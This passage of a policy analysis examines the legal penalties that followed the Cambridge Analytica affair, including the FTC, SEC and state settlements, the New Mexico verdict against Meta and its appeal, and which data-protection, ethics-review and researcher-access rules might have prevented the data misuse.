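The case against SCL Elections was narrower. David Carroll, an American professor, had asked the company for its data about him and received an incomplete answer. The ICO ordered the company to give him the rest, and it did not. The company was already insolvent when it pleaded guilty. The court punished it for disobeying the ICO and did not have to consider whether it had used Facebook data unlawfully.

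Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who could not fine Facebook under the law that applied, asked the courts to declare that the company had broken Canadian privacy law. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in 2024 that it had. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, which reserved judgment in March 2026.

### Kogan, Nix and the order to delete models

The FTC considered whether Kogan, Nix and Cambridge Analytica had deceived people. Its main evidence was the app's false promise not to collect identifiable information. It also found that Cambridge Analytica had kept claiming to belong to Privacy Shield, a scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States, after its membership had lapsed.

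Kogan and Nix settled, and neither paid a penalty, partly because the FTC generally cannot fine someone for a first deception. It can issue an order and seek penalties if the person later breaks it. The orders barred both men from misrepresenting how they collect or use personal data. Cambridge Analytica received a similar order after failing to answer the complaint.

All three also had to delete the Facebook data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. Suppose GSR's data had produced a model in which liking a certain page raises a person's predicted openness by 0.1. That number doesn't identify anyone, so a company told to delete only personal data could argue for keeping it and keep scoring new voters. The FTC's order covered such models too. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, and the FTC used it again in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that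 had trained facial recognition software on its users' pictures.

The principle behind the order was an important step, but the order probably achieved little in this case. It came three years after the 2016 election and applied to a bankrupt company and two individuals, while other people also held copies of the data. A model of this kind can be a small file of numbers, which is easy to keep and hard for a regulator to find.

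Nix's heaviest sanction came from the Insolvency Service. He accepted a ban on running British companies until October 2027, and did not dispute that he had let SCL's companies offer potentially unethical services to clients. These included bribery stings, campaigns to discourage people from voting, and the anonymous spreading of political information. This is the closest that any of these bodies came to judging the consultancy's political methods, but the ban concerned what the companies had offered to do and did not involve Facebook data.

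### Whether Facebook kept its promises

The FTC could seek a penalty from Facebook, but not from Kogan or Nix, because Facebook had already settled with it in 2012 and agreed not to mislead users about their control over their information. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that agreement, partly by letting apps collect friends' data while telling users that they could limit who saw their posts. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

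The settlement also required Facebook to cut off developers who would not certify that they followed its rules, and it required Mark Zuckerberg to certify personally that the company was complying. A federal court approved the terms in 2020. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If the judge agrees, the FTC will probably find it harder to tighten the terms by itself.

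The SEC alleged that Facebook had misled its investors. Facebook had known since 2015 that Kogan had passed on user data, but for more than two years it told investors only that user data might be misused. It paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

Users also sued, and Meta agreed to settle for $725 million. The lawsuit covered Facebook's sharing of information with third parties generally, and almost anyone in the United States who had used Facebook between 2007 and 2022 could claim. EPIC's *Meta Fined $25 Billion by New Mexican Court for Violating Privacy* describes it too narrowly, as being about the data of 87 million people. Kint recounts that the judge also sanctioned Facebook and its law firm for a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the plaintiffs.

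The $190 million settlement goes to Meta because the shareholders were suing its directors and officers on the company's behalf. The $31 billion total therefore excludes it. Among other things, the shareholders alleged that the board, to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, had agreed to pay the FTC billions more than necessary. The parties settled after the first day of the trial, before a key board member was due to testify, so the court never ruled on that allegation. A separate shareholder lawsuit in California continues.

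### The state settlement of August 2026

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with most US states over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The Alaska Attorney General (2026) valued the agreement at $17.1 billion and called it one of the largest state consumer protection settlements in history. The same 130-page document included a little-noticed agreement by Meta to pay $459,293,017.80 to resolve the claims of 46 states and two territories over Cambridge Analytica.

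In return, the states gave up their claims over the affair, including future claims based on facts not yet known. This release is probably worth more to Meta than the price suggests, because lawsuits have repeatedly uncovered new facts. Kint cites Facebook's internal report on its investigation of other apps, which the company had fought to keep sealed. It showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia and Iran had access to user data. Access does not prove misuse, but the report gave investigators a reason to look further.

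Meta reported a slightly different figure for the privacy settlement in its quarterly report, about $500 million for 49 states and territories, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). Rounding and the additional jurisdiction may explain the difference.

Divided equally, the $459.3 million would come to about $9.6 million for each of the 48 jurisdictions. New Mexico stayed out of the agreement and went to trial alone.

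### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico had sued in 2021 under its Unfair Practices Act, which prohibits businesses from misleading consumers. During a two-week trial in Santa Fe, the state's lawyers presented public statements by Facebook and its executives, including one from a 2010 newspaper article in which Zuckerberg told users, "You have control over how your information is shared" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

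The jury also heard about the investigation of other apps that Facebook promised after the scandal. A former employee testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened the investigation, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. Meta's lawyers replied that the state's evidence was outdated and that five years of work had uncovered only one other data breach.

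On 25 September the jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading. It rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19 (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*).

The verdict covered much more than Kogan's app. According to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), the 26 statements date from 2010 to 2021 and also concern misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total how much of the penalty is for the Cambridge Analytica affair. ABC News and other outlets have described the case as mainly about the quiz data, which makes the penalty look more closely tied to the affair than it was.

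### How 26 statements became 43.9 million violations

The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. The jury multiplied the number of deceptive statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). This produced 43,899,720 violations, and the jury added five for unconscionable practices.

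That is an average of about 1.69 million people per statement. New Mexico had about 2.1 million residents in 2020 but only 1.4 million active Facebook users, so the count probably includes many people who did not use Facebook. It also includes the same people many times, with about 21 violations for every resident.

The violations for deceptive statements come to $219,498,600,000 at $5,000 each. On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew found that the law would justify this amount but reduced it to $25 billion. The table compares his order with the amounts each side proposed.

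| | Total | Per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | $219.5 billion | $5,000 |
| State's request | $35 billion to $40 billion | About $800 to $910 |
| Judge's order | $25 billion | About $570 |
| Most that Meta would accept | $3.45 billion | About $79 |

The judge found that Facebook had deceived people intentionally. It had kept promising users control over their data after its own employees warned that it could not provide it. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reported further findings from the order. Facebook had said it would tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Apps linked to misuse had reached the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. In a private email about a change to privacy settings, Zuckerberg had written that users should have a chance to adjust them, "but obviously don't encourage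 it".

These findings are stronger evidence of weak oversight than the quiz app alone. Kogan's app might have been a rare failure, but Facebook notified the users of only two apps out of thousands, which suggests that it did not follow through on its response to that failure.

### Meta's case on appeal

Meta said on the day of the order that it would appeal. In its quarterly report that day, it recorded a loss for the case without disclosing the amount and warned that it might have to post a bond during the appeal. Interest runs at 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years, which would add $11 billion to $15 billion in interest if the full penalty is upheld. The judge has not yet ruled on other remedies, including the independent monitor that the state wants.

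Meta argues that New Mexico never proved that any resident saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. The law professor Peter Ormerod told Knauth and Novak Jones that this makes the count of violations the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, objected to the duplicate counting and asked how many times the same company can deceive one person.

Both objections are reasonable, but they might not reduce the penalty as much as Meta wants. If an appeals court counted only one violation for each of the 1.4 million active users, the maximum would still be $7 billion, but the penalty would fall to about $800 million at the judge's rate of $570 per violation. The final amount would therefore depend largely on whether the court also let the judge choose a new rate.

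Meta argues that the penalty is unconstitutional because it is excessive and denies the company due process. It can take this argument to the US Supreme Court if it loses in the state courts. In an earlier filing, Meta said that such a penalty would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves", according to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026). The law professor Daryl Lim noted that size alone does not make a penalty invalid, since New Mexico's law expressly allows a penalty for each willful violation.

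C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, also called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" in a statement to ABC News (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). This objection is stronger for Facebook's statements about hate speech and misinformation, which described its editorial choices, than for a factual promise about who could obtain users' data. The experts mostly doubt the amount, so a smaller penalty seems more likely than a complete victory for Meta.

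### What no court had to decide

The laws in these cases apply whether or not an advertisement persuaded anyone. The ICO could find that Facebook had handled data unlawfully, and the SEC could object to what the company told investors, without knowing whether Kogan's personality scores were accurate. The size of the penalties therefore does not indicate how much Cambridge Analytica influenced voters.

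The findings against Facebook also differ in how thoroughly they were tested. New Mexico's finding of deception followed a trial in which Meta could challenge the evidence, although the finding may change on appeal. The FTC, the SEC and the ICO ended their cases without a trial. Their conclusions about Facebook's weak control of apps are still fairly convincing, because they investigated separately and the New Mexico judge later reached a similar view.

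Critics can fairly say that these payments did not address what made the affair a political scandal. The largest concerned Facebook's promises to users, and no American regulator penalised a campaign for using the scores. The people most closely involved in that use also lost the least money. Kogan paid nothing to the FTC, Nix received a ban, and Cambridge Analytica had collapsed before regulators finished their cases against it.

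The regulators' best defence is that they used laws they could enforce. It was much easier to prove that a written promise was false than to prove an effect on voters. To punish such an effect, they would have had to show who saw which advertisement and how that person would otherwise have voted, after SCL had deleted much of the evidence.

The FTC's majority argued in 2019 that its settlement with Facebook secured more than the agency could expect to win in court, including changes to how the company was run. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the agreement left Facebook's business model intact and protected its executives. The District of Columbia's lawsuit against Facebook lends the majority's argument some support. A judge ruled for the company in 2023 without a full trial, and an appeals court did not revive the case until 2025.

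Some critics consider even $25 billion too little. Nidhi Hegde, director of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, called it "a drop in the bucket" for Meta. That is an exaggeration, since it is more than a tenth of the company's annual revenue of just over $200 billion. But it is not much larger relative to revenue than the FTC's 2019 penalty, and Meta's shares rose 2% after the announcement.

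New Mexico's penalty is 54 times what the 48 jurisdictions will receive together from their settlement, and even the $3.45 billion that Meta proposed as a limit would be more than seven times as much. The settlement looks cheap by comparison, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because New Mexico's case included statements about hate speech and misinformation, and the other states could not know in August how a jury would decide in September. By settling, they avoided years of appeals but gave up the chance to sue over anything that New Mexico's case, or a later one, might reveal about the affair.

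## Which rules on research data would have prevented it

Facebook could have prevented most of the affair by closing the friend permission to every app in April 2014, when it announced the change. Kogan set up GSR only at the end of May. Without the friend permission, GSR could have collected data only on its roughly 270,000 survey participants, who cost about $3 each. At that price, profiles of 30 million Americans would have cost nearly $90 million.

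Rules on research were less likely to stop Kogan, because he worked through a private company and used a source of data that was open to any developer with an older app. The misuse depended on six links:

- Researchers published a method for predicting traits from Likes.
- Facebook let apps reach the data of their users' friends.
- Kogan's academic position lent the project credibility.
- GSR sold personality scores to SCL.
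- GSR matched the scores to voter records.
- SCL and its contractor placed advertisements for campaigns, though nobody has established which of them used the scores.

The table shows which link each safeguard would probably have cut.

| Safeguard | Link it would have cut | Main weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the friend permission for all apps at once | Friends' data within reach | Participants could still hand over their own data |
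| Limiting data to the purpose people were told about | Sale to SCL, matching to voters | British law already had this rule, but nobody enforced it in time |
| Treating inferred traits as sensitive data | Matching to voters | The law lists political opinions but not personality |
| US ethics review | None | It ignores long-range social effects and rarely covers private companies |
| University review of academics' companies before they collect data | Academic credibility | SCL could have hired a developer from outside a university |
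| Review of harm to society before funding | Possibly publication of the method | SCL paid for the survey, so no research funder could refuse |
| Secure environments instead of copies | Sale to SCL, matching to voters | Kogan could get copies through an ordinary app |
| Contracts with audits | Sale to SCL | Facebook's contract banned the sale, but Facebook did not check |
| Vetting of researchers by a regulator | Academic credibility | Kogan would not have needed to apply |
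| Consent rules for political advertisements | Advertisements | The EU's rules don't protect American voters or cover canvassing |

### Purpose limitation and the research exemption

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main data protection law since May 2018. It allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the original purpose, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are and what the consequences might be.

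The GDPR gives scientific research more freedom. Researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose if they take precautions, such as using no more data than they need and replacing names with codes, because the GDPR treats research as compatible with the original purpose. The exemption doesn't cover reusing research data for other purposes. A supermarket may be able to let a university study its sales records, but the exemption wouldn't then let the university pass customers' details to a political campaign.

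Purpose limitation would have barred Kogan from selling his laboratory's academic data, which he denies doing. GSR's own terms allowed it to sell data but did not mention politics, so they probably did not specify the purpose clearly enough.

GSR would have had a much weaker case for using the friends' data, because the friends had agreed to nothing. Under the GDPR, an organisation that gets personal data from someone else must normally tell the people concerned within a month. Researchers can sometimes avoid this if it would take disproportionate effort, but a company selling voter profiles would struggle to claim that exception. Having to notify more than 50 million people would have made the project impractical, or at least impossible to keep secret.

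Most of these principles were not new. The UK's Data Protection Act 1998, in force when GSR collected the data, already included purpose limitation. Its research exemption did not cover data used to support decisions about particular individuals, such as which voters a campaign should approach. The law failed mainly because the regulator did not know about the sale, and the people whose data was sold had no way to find out and complain.

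Facebook paid £500,000, the maximum fine before the GDPR. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Facebook in 2018, 4% would have been about $2.2 billion. The increase matters less for a company like GSR, because the old maximum could already have bankrupted it.

Lawmakers have since considered giving research more freedom. In 2025 the UK adopted a definition that covers any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", including commercial research. The UK kept the restriction on using the exemption for decisions about particular people, which would still exclude most of what SCL wanted. The European Commission also proposed a definition that allows for commercial interests, in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports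 that the EU's member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, but that the European Parliament did not yet have one. A broad definition would help companies that do real research, but it would also make it easier for a company like GSR to claim that it does too.

### When an inferred trait counts as sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to data "revealing" someone's political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, and to data about health or sexual orientation. Using such data generally requires explicit consent or another exception listed in the law. The 2013 study raised a difficulty for this approach, because it predicted several of these traits from Likes that had no apparent connection with them.

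The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the law broadly. A Lithuanian rule required some officials to declare their partners' names, which the authorities then published online. In 2022 the court held that these names could count as sensitive data because readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from them. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that clicking a Like button makes sensitive information "manifestly" public only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that let anyone see it. This strongly counters the argument that Likes were free to use in 2012 because strangers could see them. Likes were visible to strangers by default, so most users had not made that choice.

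A score for partisanship would almost certainly be sensitive under this approach. A score for openness is harder to classify, because personality is not on the GDPR's list. Open people tend to be more liberal, so the score reveals a little about their politics. If openness had a correlation of 0.3 with liberal views, using it to guess whether someone is more or less liberal than the median would give the right answer about 60% of the time. The court has not said how accurate an inference must be before the law protects the data behind it.

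If the threshold were very low, nearly every Like would count as sensitive and the category would be almost meaningless. In the 2013 study, even a Like for "Britney Spears" was slightly informative about a man's sexuality. A threshold based only on accuracy would exclude poor predictions, but a false prediction that someone is gay can also endanger him. It would be more sensible to apply the stricter rules whenever an organisation tries to infer a protected trait, whether or not it succeeds. SCL would then have needed explicit consent to score people's politics, even if its scores were poor.

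The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted guidance on this rule in September 2026. Under its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, the ban applies even if the platform could otherwise use the data lawfully under the GDPR, so a user's explicit consent does not lift the ban. The rule covers only advertisements on platforms and does not stop a consultancy from scoring people for telephone calls or home visits.

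### What ethics committees are allowed to consider

American ethics review would have done even less to stop the affair. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, requires committees called institutional review boards to examine federally funded research on people, and many universities apply the same standards to their other research. The regulations define a study as research on people if the researchers interact with participants or use identifiable private information. They exempt secondary research using publicly available information.

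The exemption for research on public information made sense when that meant newspaper archives and court records, which usually reveal only what is written in them. It makes less sense for Likes, because a researcher can combine hundreds of public facts to infer a private one. Someone who collected public Likes in 2012 and predicted which users were gay could have argued that the study needed no full review. The myPersonality researchers had at least asked their volunteers for consent.

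The Common Rule also says that boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". That rule excludes the main danger Kosinski and colleagues described. A board could ask whether the volunteers had consented and whether the researchers kept the data safe, but it was not supposed to consider what a government might do to other people with the published method.

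This limit is defensible. Review boards exist to protect participants, and their members have no special ability to predict how a discovery will affect politics. If they could reject research for its possible social effects, they might block work on controversial subjects because they disliked its possible findings. But universities then need someone else to consider those effects.

Some universities now require ethical review even for public data. The University of St Andrews' *Social media research* guidance requires it whenever researchers collect social media data about people, however easy the data are to obtain. One of its examples is a later study in which Wang and Kosinski predicted sexual orientation from photos on dating websites without informing the people in them.

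The guidance also mentions the Cambridge case, but wrongly suggests that the research went ahead after an ethics committee had rejected it. The refusal came in 2015, after GSR had collected the data. To prevent that collection, Cambridge would have needed a rule that academics must submit plans for collecting personal data before they start, even if they intend to do it through their own companies.

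Such a rule would have given the university a chance to stop Kogan or make him choose between the contract and his post. It might not have stopped SCL. Kogan's academic position helped him meet the company and made the survey look more respectable, but people took the survey for a few dollars, and any developer with an older app could have collected their friends' data.

### Reviewing harm to society before funding

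Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to consider the effects that institutional review boards leave out. Researchers who apply to a participating grant program must describe how their project could harm society and how they will reduce the risk. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the grant until they have completed the process.

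Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford evaluated the panel's first year, when it worked with a large grant program for artificial intelligence. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and misuse of the results.

These results are encouraging, given that many researchers might have resented the process. But the survey was small, so the true share of projects influenced could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. People who depend on a grant program may also hold back criticism of its rules. The evaluation did not measure whether the process prevented harm, which would be very difficult to measure.

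A similar panel could have improved the 2013 study. The researchers had recognised that others could use the method without people's consent, so the panel would probably have asked what they planned to do about it. They could have contacted Facebook before publication and urged it to make Likes private instead of waiting for it to react. They could also have agreed in advance never to apply the model to people who had not consented, which would have ruled out the later plan to work with GSR. The panel would have had no power over GSR's survey, because SCL paid for it.

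### Analysing data without taking a copy

Anyone who gives a researcher a copy of a dataset relies on the researcher to protect it. A secure environment removes much of this risk. The data stay on a computer that the owner controls, and approved researchers log in to analyse them. They can't download the records, and staff check any results before releasing them. For example, staff might refuse to release a table if one of its cells describes only two people.

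Keeping the data in a secure environment would have helped with myPersonality, whose data were exposed when a registered researcher left a password online. A stranger with the password could still have entered the environment, but could not have taken millions of records out of it. The owner could also have logged what each user did and required a second form of identification besides the password.

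A secure environment could also have stopped GSR from matching people to voter records, because its staff could have withheld the names and locations that matching requires. But Facebook offered the same data to ordinary apps, and Kogan would not have chosen to work in a secure environment when he could download the data instead. Secure access for researchers works only if the data's owner also closes off easier ways to get the same data.

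Secure environments might also fail to stop researchers from taking out predictive models, because staff who check results mainly look for information about individuals. A model that predicts openness contains nobody's record, so it might pass the check, and the researcher could then use it elsewhere. Checkers would have to treat such a model as a product with its own risks, as the FTC did when it ordered models deleted.

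### Contracts and audits

Facebook's contract with developers should have prevented the sale. Its developer policy prohibited them from passing data to advertising companies or data brokers, even if the data were "anonymous, aggregate, or derived" (quoted in Latham, 2018, *Cambridge Analytica scandal*). Personality scores calculated from Likes are derived data, so the policy covered them.

Facebook could have discovered the problem by comparing GSR's terms with its own policy. GSR told users in its terms that it could sell their data, but Facebook's policy barred GSR from selling it to a company like SCL. That conflict was good reason to ask who the buyer was. Checking an app's terms before it collects data is easier than searching for copies afterwards, and much more likely to work.

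Later audits still have some value, especially for long-running projects. If the owners of myPersonality had audited a random 10% of their registered researchers each year, and an audit always found an exposed password, they would still have had about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of missing this one during the roughly four years it was online. An automatic weekly web search for the login details would have been more effective, since New Scientist found them with a single search.

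### What closing the data cost researchers

Facebook ended the friend permission in 2015 and restricted apps' access to data much further after the scandal broke in 2018. These changes protected users from developers like Kogan, but they also ended much ordinary research. Latham, a computer scientist, had warned within days of the first reports that companies would become more reluctant to share data and people less willing to take part in studies.

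Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) adds that some of the remaining services are very expensive or return incomplete data. Not all of this can be blamed on Cambridge Analytica, since X had a commercial reason to charge for its data and the scandal was already five years old when it ended free access.

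The affair gave platforms a respectable reason to refuse researchers access to data. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the advertisements they saw. Facebook said its settlement with the FTC required it to act to protect privacy. An FTC official replied that the settlement did not prevent research in the public interest.

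Facebook was right to be wary of tools that use volunteers to collect information about others, since Kogan's app had done that. But the New York researchers were not collecting friends' profiles. They were investigating Facebook itself, and wanted to know who was paying for political advertisements and whom the advertisements reached.

### Social Science One

Social Science One was the most ambitious voluntary attempt to reopen researchers' access to Facebook data. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched it with Facebook in April 2018. Independent academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would fund them, and Facebook would supply the data but have no right to approve the findings.

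The main dataset did not arrive until February 2020. Facebook had underestimated how hard it would be to share the data without exposing its users, and some of the foundations had threatened to withdraw. The final version described about 38 million web pages shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users in different groups had viewed or clicked on each one.

Facebook protected users with differential privacy, a method that adds random errors to published figures. The errors must be large enough that the results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's action. Suppose 100 people in some group clicked on a page, and the errors have a standard deviation of 40. The published figure might easily be 70 or 130, which is of little use to someone studying that page. But the errors tend to cancel out in an average over many pages. For 10,000 pages, the typical error in the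 average is 40/√10,000, or 0.4 clicks.

In 2021 researchers learned that Facebook had also mistakenly left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not identify. Unlike random noise, this error does not cancel out as a researcher studies more pages. If 100 users with known leanings and 100 others click on every page, the data will show 100 clicks per page instead of 200. The data would also make Facebook's audience look more political than it was.

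Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the problem by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published. The mistake may have been innocent, but it had affected research for more than a year, and outsiders could detect it only because Facebook had released a second set of figures.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is meant to solve this problem by giving researchers a legal right to data. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can ask a platform directly for data that are already public. For other data, they must apply to a national regulator, which decides whether the platform has to provide the data.

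*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, lists seven conditions for access to non-public data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, show that they need the data they request, and publish their results free of charge. Their research must also concern "systemic risk" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Platforms may provide the data through a secure environment, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* from HAKOM, the Croatian regulator.

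Kogan would have failed several of these tests. He had a commercial client, SCL, which had no intention of publishing voters' profiles as research. But harmless projects could fail too. His proposed study of whether kind people are happier was not about a systemic risk, and neither were many of the psychology papers that used myPersonality data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi found the process demanding. Their team applied on the day the system opened in October 2025 for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it met only two of the seven conditions. The researchers had failed to prove that they worked for universities because they submitted documents in the wrong language. They admit their mistakes and conclude that Article 40 is a legal procedure that requires help from university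 lawyers and security staff.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Four months later, regulators had still not approved a single application for non-public data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller that the media researcher Axel Bruns summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

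Researchers have had more success with public data, but their success depends heavily on the platform. X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Bruns's notes on another talk. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission has also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access.

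The law could still become important. Platforms that break it risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and in August 2026 the Commission extended its strictest rules to ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But the route to non-public data had not yet produced any research almost a year after it opened.

### Who should judge a platform's effects

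The argument for keeping data closed is that users can't protect themselves from researchers they have never heard of. Once someone has copied a dataset, neither the user nor the platform can reliably get it back. Even honest researchers can be careless, as the myPersonality leak showed.

The argument for opening platform data to outside researchers is that a platform has a strong interest in what the research finds. If only Facebook can study Facebook, the public has to take the company's word about whether it harms teenagers, spreads false stories or influences elections. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, for example, Facebook was in the best position to know which voters had seen SCL's advertisements, and outsiders still don't know.

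Working with a platform gives researchers better data but does not remove the conflict. For the 2020 US election, Meta let a group of academics run large experiments on Facebook and Instagram and publish the results without needing its approval. Michael Wagner, the project's invited observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics depended on Meta employees to handle the data and explain what was available. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary news feed around the election, so one experiment had compared an alternative feed with an unusual version of Facebook's own.

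Both sides are right about different kinds of data. An archive of political advertisements reveals little about private individuals and could be open to everyone. Private messages and personality scores are much more dangerous, and very few researchers need their own copies. Article 40 is well designed for those data because a regulator decides who gets access and a secure environment limits what they can take. Platforms objected that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, but Bruns points out that the same companies sell data.

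The drawback of this compromise is delay. A regulator that examines every application closely will prevent some misuse, but if it takes years to approve the first one, the platform alone still decides who gets access in the meantime.

### The EU's rules on political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising does not concern research, but it would have been the most direct obstacle to what SCL was selling. It has applied since 10 October 2025. Under Article 18 of the European Union regulation, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must meet three conditions. Ruth, the invented voter whose friend took GSR's survey, shows how they work:

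1. The organisation must have collected the data from the person concerned. GSR got Ruth's data through a friend, so SCL could not have used them.
2. The person must have given explicit consent to the use of the data specifically for political advertising. Even the friend had only agreed to terms that did not mention politics.
3. The targeting must not involve profiling with sensitive data. A score for Ruth's political views would break this rule even if she had consented to it.

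People who refuse consent must be able to use the service without political advertisements. Data protection regulators can fine those who break the targeting rules up to the GDPR's maximum. Parties writing to their own members and subscribers are exempt, as long as they do not use personal data to select who gets which message.

These rules are so strict that Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Some political advertisements still get past the companies' bans, as The Irish Times reported in *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026). Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found similar failures during Hungary's election in April 2026.

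The campaign group Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that the law has backfired. It says that mainstream German parties relied on paid advertisements much more than the far-right AfD did, so they lost more when the platforms stopped selling them. The group would have preferred a law that only required transparency. Its argument about which parties lost more is convincing, but it doesn't estimate how many votes the change affected. The number may be small, because most political advertisements do little to persuade people.

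The loss of public information is easier to show. Ads on Meta's platforms came with a record of who had paid for them, but influencers and anonymous accounts often disclose nothing. The EU opened a repository for political ads on 12 October 2026, but only as a voluntary pilot, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

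### Germany's 2025 election

Germany offers some evidence that parties can do without psychological profiling. *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting* (Repp, 2026), a study of the February 2025 federal election, concluded that parties had "largely abandoned" such profiling. One expert Repp interviewed described an informal agreement among almost all the parties not to use microtargeting. Another said that campaigns usually targeted people by postcode, estimated income or ten-year age groups.

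Repp gives part of the credit to the EU's advertising law, but the law's targeting rules can't be part of the reason because they did not apply until nearly eight months after the election. The GDPR, public hostility to microtargeting and the modest benefits of personality scores are better explanations. Parties may also have prepared for the new law early, but the study does not show this.

The evidence is also thin because the paper grew out of a bachelor's thesis and relies on three interviews, and parties have a reason to deny using a technique that voters dislike. Repp also does not establish how much German parties had used psychological profiling before. They may have barely tried it, which would make "abandoned" too strong a word.

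More interestingly, he claims that the platforms' own algorithms now do much of the targeting. He cites the newspaper Die Zeit's analysis of the videos that platforms recommended to users aged 21 to 25. The table compares each party's share of the videos that parties posted with its share of those that platforms recommended.

| Party | Share of videos posted | Share of videos recommended |
|---|---|---|
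| SPD | 24.1% | 14.1% |
| AfD | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| CDU/CSU | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| Die Linke | 9.7% | 27.6% |

Die Linke, a left-wing party, got almost three times its share of the videos posted, and the AfD nearly twice. Neither spent much on advertising. Repp puts the AfD's spending on Google and Meta at about €943,000, compared with €4.26 million for the Greens. Who Targets Me, whose data he used, gives the AfD only 2.75% of about €14 million, or €385,000. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are far below what the Greens spent.

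The recommendations do not show that the algorithms inferred anyone's personality. Platforms may have recommended more of these parties' videos simply because young users watched them for longer. But a party that posts a video and lets the platform find its audience needs no voter profiles of its own, and the EU's rules on paid advertisements mostly do not cover this practice.

### When a model can work from ordinary text

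Language models can now make rough guesses about personality from ordinary writing, without a survey to train them. If a political party had 50,000 emails from residents about potholes and parking, an employee could use a model to rate every writer's openness without a quiz app, a university or any data from Facebook. Many safeguards, however, are based on the assumption that a campaign needs a special dataset like Kogan's.

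Several safeguards would fail in this situation. Keeping the prediction method secret would be pointless, because the party needs only a general-purpose model. Nobody would apply for access to a research dataset, so the project would never go through an ethics committee, a funding panel or a secure environment. An order to delete any model built with the emails would achieve little, since the party would not have built one and could do the same thing again with another company's model.

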